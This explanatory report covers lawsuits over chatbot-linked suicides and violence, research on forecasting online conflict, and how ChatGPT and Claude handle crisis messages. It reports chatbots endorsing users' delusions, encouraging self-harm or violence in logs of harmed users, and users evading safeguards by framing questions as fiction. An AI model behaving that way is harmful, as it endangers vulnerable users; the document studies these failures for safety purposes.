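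That line suits claims about sustaining better than claims about a single message. One sentence endorsing a delusion looks like content, while a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, over thousands of messages, looks more like a feature of the chatbot. But defendants can object that this tendency exists only in the sentences the chatbot produces, so a jury can't condemn it without judging those sentences.

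The failure-to-warn claim survived because the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Such a claim fails if the plaintiff never read the warnings or already knew of the risk, so it will probably help parents more than adults who kept using a chatbot after seeing it make mistakes. Judge Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at the boy, not his mother.

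The defendants' main argument was that the Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Judge Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The free-speech organisation FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), the mother's lawyers welcome the decision for focusing on whether the model is a defective product whose harms the defendants had a duty to prevent.

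The judge also let claims continue against Google, which allegedly supplied technology and computing power for the app. A chatbot's share of the responsibility may therefore fall on several companies.

Her order doesn't decide whether the suicide was a superseding cause or how much anyone was at fault. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties have since settled, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), so no jury will decide those questions in this case.

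### OpenAI's defence in Raine

In its November 2025 answer to Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had been at risk for years before he used the chatbot, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also pointed out that ChatGPT had repeatedly referred him to help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work.

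The argument about prior risk is a good answer to a claim that ChatGPT gave him the idea of suicide, but a weaker one to a claim that ChatGPT sustained it. His history makes it more likely that he would have died even without the chatbot, but he had also told the chatbot that he was vulnerable. OpenAI's strongest point is that a service with so many users will inevitably talk to some people who would have died by suicide whatever it wrote, and a transcript can't show whether a particular user was one of them.

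The terms of use could matter to comparative fault, or to a defence that the user misused the product. Misuse usually helps a manufacturer only if it wasn't reasonably foreseeable. A company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore an age rule, and that some users will claim a dangerous question is for a story. But a jury might think it unfair to ignore a user's deliberate steps to get around a safeguard, even if the user is 16.

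The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but how much they count for depends on what ChatGPT wrote after each one.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since the start of 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred one possible defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

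Supporters of the bill, including the Organization for Social Media Safety, feared that companies would spend years in court arguing that a chatbot was responsible for itself. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the aim but worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence were still available. The final statute lets defendants present evidence on all three subjects the opponents had listed.

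AB 316 therefore leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the company. OpenAI can still argue in a California court that a user was suicidal before he opened ChatGPT, or that a parent or doctor was partly at fault. But it can't assign a share to ChatGPT itself. This could matter particularly for sustaining, because Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier endorsements were the largest influence on its later ones. Without the statute, a company might have tried to argue that the model's earlier replies led to the harmful ones and that nobody was to blame.

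The practical effect may be small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence, and plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case, including causation.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Many of the claims against OpenAI are now in one proceeding in San Francisco. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy agreed at the end of January 2026 to coordinate the California cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. MLex counts 12 cases and Daily Journal 13. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the suits by Allan Brooks and the Raine family among the coordinated cases.

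These cases will raise different questions about causation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five of the eight concern deaths, and only two concern minors. Brooks is alive, so OpenAI can't argue that a suicide broke the chain of causation, but it could argue that he was an adult who chose to continue for 300 hours.

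Plaintiffs increasingly accuse ChatGPT of sustaining a harm, and some effectively concede that they started it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions with ChatGPT, which allegedly drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Pleading the case this way avoids a dispute over who started the harm, but it leaves room for the company to argue that he would have become just as ill without ChatGPT.

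Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams, has led to two lawsuits against OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the executor of her estate and Soelberg's estate are suing separately. OpenAI has failed to stop his estate's case. Courts could divide fault quite differently in the two cases, because Soelberg's own conduct would count against his estate, whereas Adams never used ChatGPT. In her case, OpenAI would naturally argue that her son's decision to kill her was the superseding cause.

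OpenAI relies on foreseeability in cases about attacks on strangers. A woman has sued it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI's first argument would matter less under Judge Conway's approach in Garcia, because that approach concerns a general risk. But warning the police is much more intrusive than putting a warning on a product, and a duty to warn the police could affect many users who would never hurt anyone.

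A court can also order a company to stop sustaining a danger before anyone has decided who is to blame. In April 2026 a woman said that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. Such an order requires much less evidence about past events than an award of damages, but a user may easily get around it with a second account, like the one the Tumbler Ridge shooter had.

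Plaintiffs were still filing new suits in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five complaints by private plaintiffs and eight by state attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, in a single week. Many of the states' claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. If the claims rest on consumer-protection law, the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular person's death, which is the hardest question in the families' cases.

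In the same week, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, according to Harrison Dupré. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims must compete for its remaining assets. Even if a court assigns most of the fault to a chatbot's maker, the injured user may collect only part of the damages.

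## What does research on moderating online arguments say about timing?

Studies of online arguments mostly favour stepping in early. Deleting a rule-breaking comment reduced later rule-breaking in short threads, and asking people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it led to about 6% fewer such replies. Talking to offenders afterwards had no measurable effect on what they posted next. But nobody can yet predict which arguments will turn nasty without raising many false alarms. The findings apply only partly to chatbots, because people in a thread become hostile to each other, while a conversation with a chatbot often becomes harmful because the user and chatbot agree.

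### Who attacks first

In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) searched Wikipedia's public talk pages, where editors discuss articles, for conversations that began politely and ended in a personal attack. A program picked out candidates, and the researchers kept only those in which three paid raters all saw an attack in the last comment. They paired each with a conversation from the same page that stayed civil, so that touchy topics wouldn't explain the difference. The 1,270 conversations averaged 4.6 comments.

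The eventual attacker had opened the conversation in about 48% of cases, so knowing who opened it is almost no help in predicting who will attack. The researchers chose only conversations in which the attacker was one of the first two speakers, so this figure excludes attacks by people who joined later.

The "attacker" is the person raters recorded as the first to insult the other, but the other person may have helped provoke the insult, as in the marriage where he withdraws and she nags. When the future attacker opened the conversation, the other person's first reply tended to be confrontational too, with more uses of "you" than in conversations that stayed civil. When the other person opened, their comment looked much more like the start of a civil conversation, and the warning signs mostly appeared once the attacker joined in.

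Those signs were blunt questions and sentences beginning with "you". Greetings, thanks and hedges such as "it seems" were more common in conversations that stayed civil. A program that looked for such cues in only the first comment and first reply correctly picked which conversation in a pair would end in an attack 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Volunteers were right 72% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. The opening therefore contains some warning of an attack, but not enough for people or the program to predict it reliably.

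### Ordinary people and repeat starters

If a few nasty people were responsible for most attacks, moderators could prevent most of them by banning those people. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether circumstances can make ordinary people behave badly. They paid 667 people to take a quiz and then comment on an article about the 2016 Democratic primaries. Half got a quiz that was too hard to finish, which put them in a worse mood. The first three comments under the article were either hostile or harmless. Two raters who didn't know which version a person had seen then judged each new comment.

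| | Harmless first comments | Hostile first comments |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy quiz** | 35% | 47% |
| **Hard quiz** | 49% | 68% |

The percentages are the share of new comments that the raters classed as trolling. Each circumstance raised that share, and the two together nearly doubled it. The starting level of 35% reflects a broad definition of trolling, which included irrelevant remarks such as a prediction that Ted Cruz might become president. Because the researchers assigned people to the conditions, the differences are good evidence that mood and other people's comments cause some of the bad behaviour.

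Among 16.5 million comments on the news site CNN.com, 26% of those that readers flagged as abusive came from people with no earlier record of flagged comments. Cheng and colleagues could predict whether someone's next comment would be flagged better from the preceding comments in the discussion than from the person's own history. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) also found that toxicity (rude or abusive language) in 1.18 million conversations was spread across many slightly or moderately toxic users.

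Organised attacks are more concentrated. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) studied 36,000 Reddit communities over 40 months. The researchers looked for posts in one community that linked disparagingly to a discussion in another and sent a wave of members there to comment. For example, a post on a conspiracy forum mocked the "brainwashed idiots" in a discussion about documentaries, and several members went there and posted angry comments. The researchers found 1,809 such attacks, and fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of them.

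Some of that concentration may just reflect size, because a large community writes more posts of every kind. Within the communities, highly active members wrote the posts that started the attacks, but the members who carried them out were much less active than average. So different people can start a conflict and keep it going, and banning those who start it works only if the ban comes before the others arrive.

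### Does hostility last?

A hostile start can affect a discussion for a long time. Cheng and colleagues compared CNN.com discussions of similar topics and sizes. If readers had flagged the first comment, they flagged 3.1% of later comments by other people, compared with 1.7% otherwise. In the second half of the discussion, the gap was smaller but remained, at 2.1% and 1.3%. The rate also rose with the number of earlier flagged comments. When someone joined a small group of replies at the fifth comment, readers flagged that comment 2% of the time if none of the first four had been flagged, 7% if one had, and 49% if all four had. A subject that makes everyone angry could explain part of this pattern, but probably not the similar result in the experiment, where everyone read the same article.

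Someone whose comment had been flagged was also about twice as likely as a comparable person to have their next comment flagged in a new discussion (4.6% against 2.1%). The risk was highest if they posted again within five minutes and fell as the gap grew. This may be because a pause calms people down, or because calmer people wait longer before they post.

The length of a conversation is a poor measure of whether people are sustaining a fight. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) reports that conversations containing toxic tweets tended to be longer, but that among these toxic conversations, the longer ones were less toxic. The first result could arise simply because longer conversations have more comments that could be toxic. If every comment independently had a 1% chance of being toxic, 5% of threads with five comments would contain a toxic one, compared with 39% of threads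 with 50. An early study of about 900 discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers work together, found a median of 11 comments in toxic discussions and six in the rest. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found a considerably weaker link between length and toxicity in a much larger sample.

Many hostile exchanges die down on their own. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) found that toxicity on Reddit generally fades within two or three levels of replies. Conflicts between communities may be harder to end, since *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) found that 77.2% of them went in both directions.

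Ignoring an attacker isn't necessarily the best way to end a conflict, either. In the Reddit attacks, members of the target community were more likely to stay active afterwards if they had answered the attackers directly and angrily. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a fierce defence may protect a community. Or the most committed members may be the ones who both fight back and stay.

### Forecasts that change with each comment

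A moderator who wants to act before an attack needs a forecast that is updated with each new comment. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduced CRAFT, the first program to make such forecasts. One part of CRAFT turns each comment into a list of numbers, a second combines those lists in order into a running summary of the conversation, and a third uses the summary to calculate the probability that an attack is coming. CRAFT raises an alarm if that probability passes a set threshold after any comment.

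CRAFT was tested on conversations from Wikipedia and from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Half of the conversations in each test ended badly. CRAFT correctly predicted the outcome of 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations and 63.4% of the Reddit ones, but it raised false alarms in 44% and 51% of the calm ones. Correct alarms came about three comments before the attack on Wikipedia and four on Reddit. For more than half of the Wikipedia attacks it predicted, the alarm came at least three hours ahead, which would give a moderator time to read the discussion.

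CRAFT's alarms depended partly on the order of the comments. When the researchers shuffled the comments before the one that set off an alarm, about a fifth of the alarms on Wikipedia and 12% of those on Reddit disappeared. A blunt remark followed by a polite one apparently signals something different from the same two remarks reversed, and a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect that difference.

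Newer language models are only slightly better at predicting attacks. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 ChangeMyView conversations. The best, Google's Gemma2 9B, was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the older CRAFT model. Gemma2 caught 76.1% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 34.2% of the calm conversations.

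On a real forum, where attacks are rare, most alarms from such a model would be false. If one conversation in 100 ended in an attack, a model with Gemma2's error rates would catch 76 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 conversations and raise nearly 3,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 45 would be right. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. In *Thread With Caution* (2022), a study of a tool called *ConvoWizard*, 62% of the people who used the tool reported false alarms as a common issue. It shows ChangeMyView users how tense their discussion is and whether their draft would make it worse.

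Some alarms are false because the conversation recovers, so Tran and colleagues also measured how often a model withdrew an alarm as the conversation continued. By the end of the conversation, Gemma2 had withdrawn a false alarm in 8.4% of all cases and a correct one in 6.6%. Because it raised far more correct alarms than false ones in this balanced test, these figures amount to about half of its false alarms and a sixth of its correct ones. Waiting for more comments therefore improves the forecast but leaves less time to prevent the attack.

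People seem to be better than models at judging when to wait. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) describes a game in which nine volunteers revealed conversations one comment at a time and decided after each whether to raise an alarm about a coming attack. By their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2, but raised false alarms in 15.6% of the calm conversations, compared with the model's 36.2%. However, they missed more attacks and raised their alarms later than the model did.

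The volunteers raised the alarm at a lower average estimated risk than the model did (0.61 versus 0.72). Yet the estimated risk fell right after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people sense when tension is about to pass.

Part of that gap may come from how it was measured. The estimates come from the model itself, which raises an alarm only when its estimate is unusually high. An unusually high estimate tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing in the conversation has changed. The volunteers raised alarms when the model's estimates were lower, so smaller drops would be expected afterward. Their much lower rate of false alarms doesn't depend on the estimates, but it was measured on only 84 conversations.

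Kim and colleagues then made a forecasting model wait in a similar way. At a tense moment, the model simulates possible next comments. If some of them plausibly lead to a recovery, it waits for the real comment before deciding whether to raise an alarm. The researchers report substantially fewer false alarms with no loss of accuracy.

### Before, during and after the offence

Three large studies tested the effects of intervening, each at a different time. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) warned Twitter users before they posted. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) measured what happened after Facebook's software removed a comment. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk with a chatbot after moderators had removed their comments.

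| Measure | Timing | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (Katsaros and colleagues) | Before posting | 219,052 users, half of them warned | 6.4% fewer offensive replies |
| Deletion (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Right after posting | 412 million comments | Less rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments; no clear effect in longer ones |
| Hiding (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Right after posting | The same comments | No clear effect |
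| Chatbot conversation (Foote and colleagues) | After removal, mostly within days | 893 users, including a control group | No significant change over four weeks |

On Twitter, software checked each reply as its writer tried to send it. If the reply looked offensive, half of the users saw a screen asking whether they wanted to edit it, delete it or send it anyway. They sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over six weeks, the warned users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 for the others, and the total number of replies didn't fall significantly.

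Cancelled replies explain less than half of that difference. Each warned user wrote about 1.9 replies that qualified for a warning, and 9% of those were cancelled, or about 0.17 per user. The rest of the difference must come from milder revisions and from changes in what people wrote later. Katsaros and colleagues report that warned users later wrote fewer offensive tweets. But warnings became somewhat less effective with repetition, as people became more likely to send the reply unchanged.

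Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a natural comparison because Facebook couldn't ethically leave threatening comments up at random. Facebook's software gives each comment a score for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. It hides comments above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. A comment just over the deletion threshold is almost the same as one just under it, but much more likely to be deleted. To estimate the effect of deletion, the researchers compared what followed the two kinds of comment and divided the difference by the jump in the chance of deletion.

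In threads with no more than 20 comments at the time, deleting a comment led to 0.95 fewer later comments that the software hid or deleted. This is a large effect, since similar threads just under the threshold averaged about 1.5 such comments. The reduction was nearly as large (0.88) without counting comments by the person whose comment was deleted, which suggests that the deletion influenced other people too.

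Deletion also shortened the threads by about 13 comments out of 28, so much of the fall in rule-breaking must have come from there being less conversation. By a rough calculation from the averages, the share of comments that broke the rules fell from 5.4% to 3.8%. The people whose comments Facebook deleted, by contrast, soon went back to posting as much as before, but still broke the rules less often four weeks later.

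For longer threads, the estimate runs from about three fewer violations to nearly eight more. That range includes the benefit found in short threads, so it doesn't prove that deletion comes too late once a thread has 20 comments. A single comment may matter less in a long thread because fewer people see it, but there were also fewer long threads to measure. The comparison supports acting early in the sense that only early action has a proven benefit.

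The Reddit trial tested a slower and more ambitious intervention. Seven communities let the researchers write to people whose comments moderators had removed and a classifier had rated as toxic. About 12% agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned some to a control group and offered the rest a conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The chatbots used several approaches, such as telling stories, citing the community's rules or asking what makes an online conversation productive.

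In the second wave, the bots asked about online behaviour in general instead of the removed comment. Of these conversations, 34% included some self-reflection and 11% some hostility. One user promised to practise what they preached and "spread less toxicity online". However, over the next four weeks, neither the toxicity of the participants' comments nor the number of people who had comments removed differed significantly from the control group's.

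People who had been more toxic before the trial were also more likely to be hostile to the bot. Foote and colleagues suggest that the thoughtful participants may have been people who rarely offended anyway, so they had little to improve. The median conversation had only three messages from each side, and today's models are far more capable, so a longer or better conversation might work. But the trial is a warning against judging a safety measure by what people say during it, because a user who tells a chatbot that he feels calmer may still act as he would have without the conversation.

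### What carries over to chatbots

The forecasts don't transfer well to chatbot conversations. A program trained on arguments detects blunt questions and growing hostility, but the chatbots in the logs of harmed users were mostly sycophantic. When the chatbot told the woman with the noisy neighbour that her instincts were sound, such a program would probably have classed the exchange as friendly. Developers would have to retrain it on chatbot conversations that went wrong. Even moving a forecaster from one forum to another has been little studied, according to *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026).

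Retraining a model requires example conversations with known outcomes, which are much easier to find on a forum than among chatbot conversations. A ChangeMyView thread counts as derailed if a moderator removes a comment for rudeness. Chatbot conversations have no similar marker for a delusion, and a suicide attempt happens outside the chat.

A harmful conversation with a chatbot also may not die down as many hostile threads do. People can leave a thread and bystanders can disagree, but a chatbot answers every message, and a private conversation has no bystanders. Readers can flag a nasty comment on CNN.com, but the only reader of a private chat is the user, who may be delighted with what the chatbot wrote.

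The finding that bad comments lead to more bad comments carries over better to chatbots, because a chatbot's earlier replies also shape its later ones. Removing a harmful message should therefore help in both online arguments and chatbot conversations, as replacing one did in Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated conversations. But people who have already read the message will still remember it.

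A chatbot's maker controls one of the two parties to the conversation, which no forum moderator does. Twitter could only ask people to reconsider their replies, and they sent most of them anyway. A company can check each of its chatbot's draft replies and rewrite the bad ones. Asking users to reconsider their messages, as Twitter did, would often be a mistake. A person about to write that he is suicidal should send that message, and a screen asking whether he is sure might stop him.

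This power also changes how much harm a false alarm does. One correct alarm in 45 is far too few to justify deleting comments or calling the police, but it might justify a slightly more careful reply, which does little harm to the other 44 users. The evidence is better later in a conversation, but by then the chatbot may have endorsed the belief several times. A company could therefore reasonably start with mild changes on weak evidence and save stronger measures for clearer cases.

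A company that moderates its own chatbot's conversations is judging its own product's messages, and it may lose a customer if it ends a conversation the user enjoys. The moderators of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, have little to gain from any particular argument continuing. Outsiders can also study moderation on Reddit because the threads are public, but researchers needed donated logs to see what chatbots wrote to the people they harmed.

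Crisis counselling by text message is more like a chatbot conversation than a forum is. It is private, it has two parties, and an organisation is responsible for one of them. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) looks at pivotal moments, when the session could turn out well or badly depending on what the counsellor writes next. In sessions that ended well, the counsellors' replies at these moments had more often improved the outlook. The replies may not have caused the good endings, since some people may be easier to help than others.

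Adam Raine's message about leaving evidence for someone to find looks like a pivotal moment. A filter might rate it no more dangerous than many of his other messages, although it was a better opportunity to intervene than most of them. To find such moments, a chatbot's maker would need to forecast how much difference the next reply could make, as well as how much danger the user is in.

The counselling study doesn't directly provide that forecast, because it measures the risk that the person will drop out of the session. Staying in the conversation is usually a good sign in counselling, but a user who has spent 300 hours on a false theory may recover by leaving.

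## Does stepping in at the moment of escalation work?

Stepping in at the moment of escalation works in part. The better current models usually reply well when someone openly states a suicidal intention, and some systems can also bring in a helpline, a human reviewer or a relative. But these measures start only after a message that looks dangerous, and in a delusional spiral that message often comes late or not at all. The results that OpenAI and Anthropic publish also measure only what their chatbots write, so they can't show whether fewer users come to harm.

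### From a message to a response

An intervention at the moment of escalation usually starts with a classifier that scores how likely the latest message, or a window of recent ones, is to show, for example, suicidal intent. If the score passes a threshold, the system acts. The tool that Moore and colleagues ran on the logs of harmed users scored each message from 0 to 10. The researchers set the threshold for a match at seven for most codes and nine for codes about harm.

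The system can then change the chatbot's reply, display a helpline, hand the conversation to another model, alert a human reviewer or contact someone outside the chat. Most prominent AI companies already use some mix of interventions, according to *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. OpenAI and Anthropic describe theirs in some detail.

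| Response | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reply | Training to de-escalate; notes on earlier warning signs | Training and standing instructions to respond with care |
| Offer a helpline | Local helplines | A banner with helplines and a safety-plan tool |
| Switch model | In testing from September 2025 | Not in its suicide and self-harm protocol |
| Alert a reviewer | For serious signs of self-harm or violence | Procedures for concerns that people report to the company |
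| Contact someone else | Parents, a chosen contact or the police | Not in its suicide and self-harm protocol |

A separate detector, not the model that writes the replies, triggers the helpline banner in Claude. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company would rather offer help needlessly than miss someone who could use it. After a user sees the banner, it doesn't reappear for about two hours, though Claude's own replies can still mention a helpline. The gap avoids nagging, but a user can send many messages in that time. Adam Raine was sending ChatGPT hundreds a day by the end. According to Anthropic's protocol, the detector also reacts to fiction centred on suicide, so calling a question research for a story shouldn't be enough to prevent the banner from appearing.

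ChatGPT can also alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative, who has to accept. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, but sees none of the chat.

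This comes close to what Adam Raine seems to have wanted when he wrote about leaving evidence for someone to find. Because he was a minor, he would have needed the separate parental alerts, which work only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. An isolated adult may have nobody to nominate. An alert could be dangerous if the user has delusions about the contact, as Stein-Erik Soelberg did about his mother.

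For violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated flags, human review, bans and, if the risk seems imminent and credible, a referral to the police. The criteria now allow for users who never mention a target, a method and a time. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI detected and reviewed the account but judged it to be below the threshold for calling the police. The Logic reports that the company has since said it would refer the same account under its new rules. The problem in that case was the threshold, so a better classifier would have made no difference.

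Switching models is less drastic. OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the switch was temporary and happened one message at a time. This may help, because GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o when both continued the same histories in *DelusionEval*. But extra reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.4 in that test, so the choice of model probably matters more than how long it reasons. Once the danger seems to have passed, the usual model resumes with all the old messages still in its context.

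### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

In the logs of the 19 harmed users, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. It did worse with the 82 messages that expressed violent thoughts, discouraging violence after 16.7% and encouraging or assisting it after 33.3%. One passage of the March 2026 paper gives the last figure as 17%, which looks like a slip, because the paper's introduction and chart both give a third, as does the summary Moore and colleagues published with the conference version.

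At least a third of the suicidal messages and half of the violent ones therefore got neither discouragement nor encouragement from the chatbot. Sometimes it only acknowledged the feeling, which can be a good start but isn't enough on its own.

The chatbot may have handled the violent messages worse because they grew out of stories it had helped to build. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. Objecting to the violence would have required the chatbot to contradict a story it had been telling for some time.

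These rates come from people who were harmed, and mostly from GPT-4o, so they would be a poor estimate for ordinary users of newer models. Moore and colleagues also suspect that helpline numbers don't do enough, because many participants had repeated crises while messaging. They propose that crisis responders join the chat directly. The repeated crises are weak evidence against helplines, though, since a person who called one and got better would be less likely to end up in this sample.

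Newer models rarely write something harmful in a crisis, but they often leave out part of what a clinician would do. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and a checklist for each conversation, starting the checklist from a model's draft. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step toward outside help that the clinicians had specified.

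That figure overstates the problem. In a sample of 200 of these conversations, 94.5% contained some route to human help, though often a generic one, and 82% still had one in the final reply. Longer replies also scored higher, partly because they can cover more checklist items, but a person in crisis may not want to read 700 words. More troubling, the models did hardly any better when the user was already acting on a plan than when the user was still making one.

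### When the distress is part of a delusion

A crisis is harder to handle if the user presents it as something else, such as a spiritual task. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by simulating each conversation twice, once with a distressed and deluded user and once with the same user distressed in the same way but without the delusion. The 30 fictional users were based on 40 reported cases, and each had one of three kinds of delusion: that the AI was sentient or godlike, that they had a special emotional bond with it, or that they had received a spiritual revelation.

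Each conversation had 16 turns. The user began with small talk, which was the same in both versions, then moved through mild and moderate distress, and in the last four turns disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone. One language model played the user and another rated each reply. The second model's ratings agreed well with those of human raters on the safety measures. Variations in pace and in the chatbot's instructions brought the total to 4,200 conversations across six models.

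GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. Those three were also less likely to direct the user toward help when the conversation involved a delusion. OLMo-3-7B directed the user toward help at least once during the last four turns in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%. Counted by reply, OLMo's rate fell from 37.2% to 8.3%, which is the 4.5-fold suppression mentioned in the paper's abstract.

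GPT-5.5, Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B directed deluded users toward help more often than other users, so the opposite pattern isn't true of chatbots in general. The delusion seems to have served as an early warning for the better models, and Haiku was already intervening in 67% of conversations at the first sign of mild distress. The average over all six models hides this split. On average, a delusion multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.62 at mild distress. In the final phase, that effect was multiplied by 0.39, to 0.63, so a delusion lowered the odds by about 37%.

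The weaker models detected distress when Aquilina and colleagues told them to assess it before replying. The models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns with a delusion and at least 93% of those without. The researchers call the difference between noticing distress and acting on it a "recognition-intervention gap". Their evidence for this gap is limited because a model that can rate distress on request may not take it into account when nobody asks. A model may also rate someone as moderately distressed without noticing that they intend to hurt themselves.

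In delusional conversations, a run of replies that accepted the user's premises was correlated with clearly less intervention later (−0.44), while in conversations without a delusion it was correlated with slightly more (0.26). Comforting the user was associated with a similar reduction in later intervention in both versions. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt", which makes it harder for the chatbot to step outside the story when the crisis comes. This fits evidence from the chat logs that a chatbot's earlier replies may influence its later ones, although a correlation can't show that accepting the premises caused the later failure to intervene.

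### Can instructions close the gap?

Aquilina and colleagues then tried seven changes on the four models that had done badly. In ordinary conversations, telling a model to assess the user's distress first cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times their previous level. In conversations involving a delusion, that ratio was 2.69 times as high, so the odds barely changed (0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97).

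The only change that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions was having the model assess whether the user was deluded and then write itself a recommendation for how to reply. With this change, the odds of directing a deluded user toward help also rose from 43% to about 71% of the odds for a user without a delusion, though chance could explain the increase (p = 0.098).

The method also relies on the model to recognise a delusion, and the models that most needed help were bad at this. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were distressed but not delusional. A company could improve the design by using a stronger model as the detector instead of asking the chatbot to check itself.

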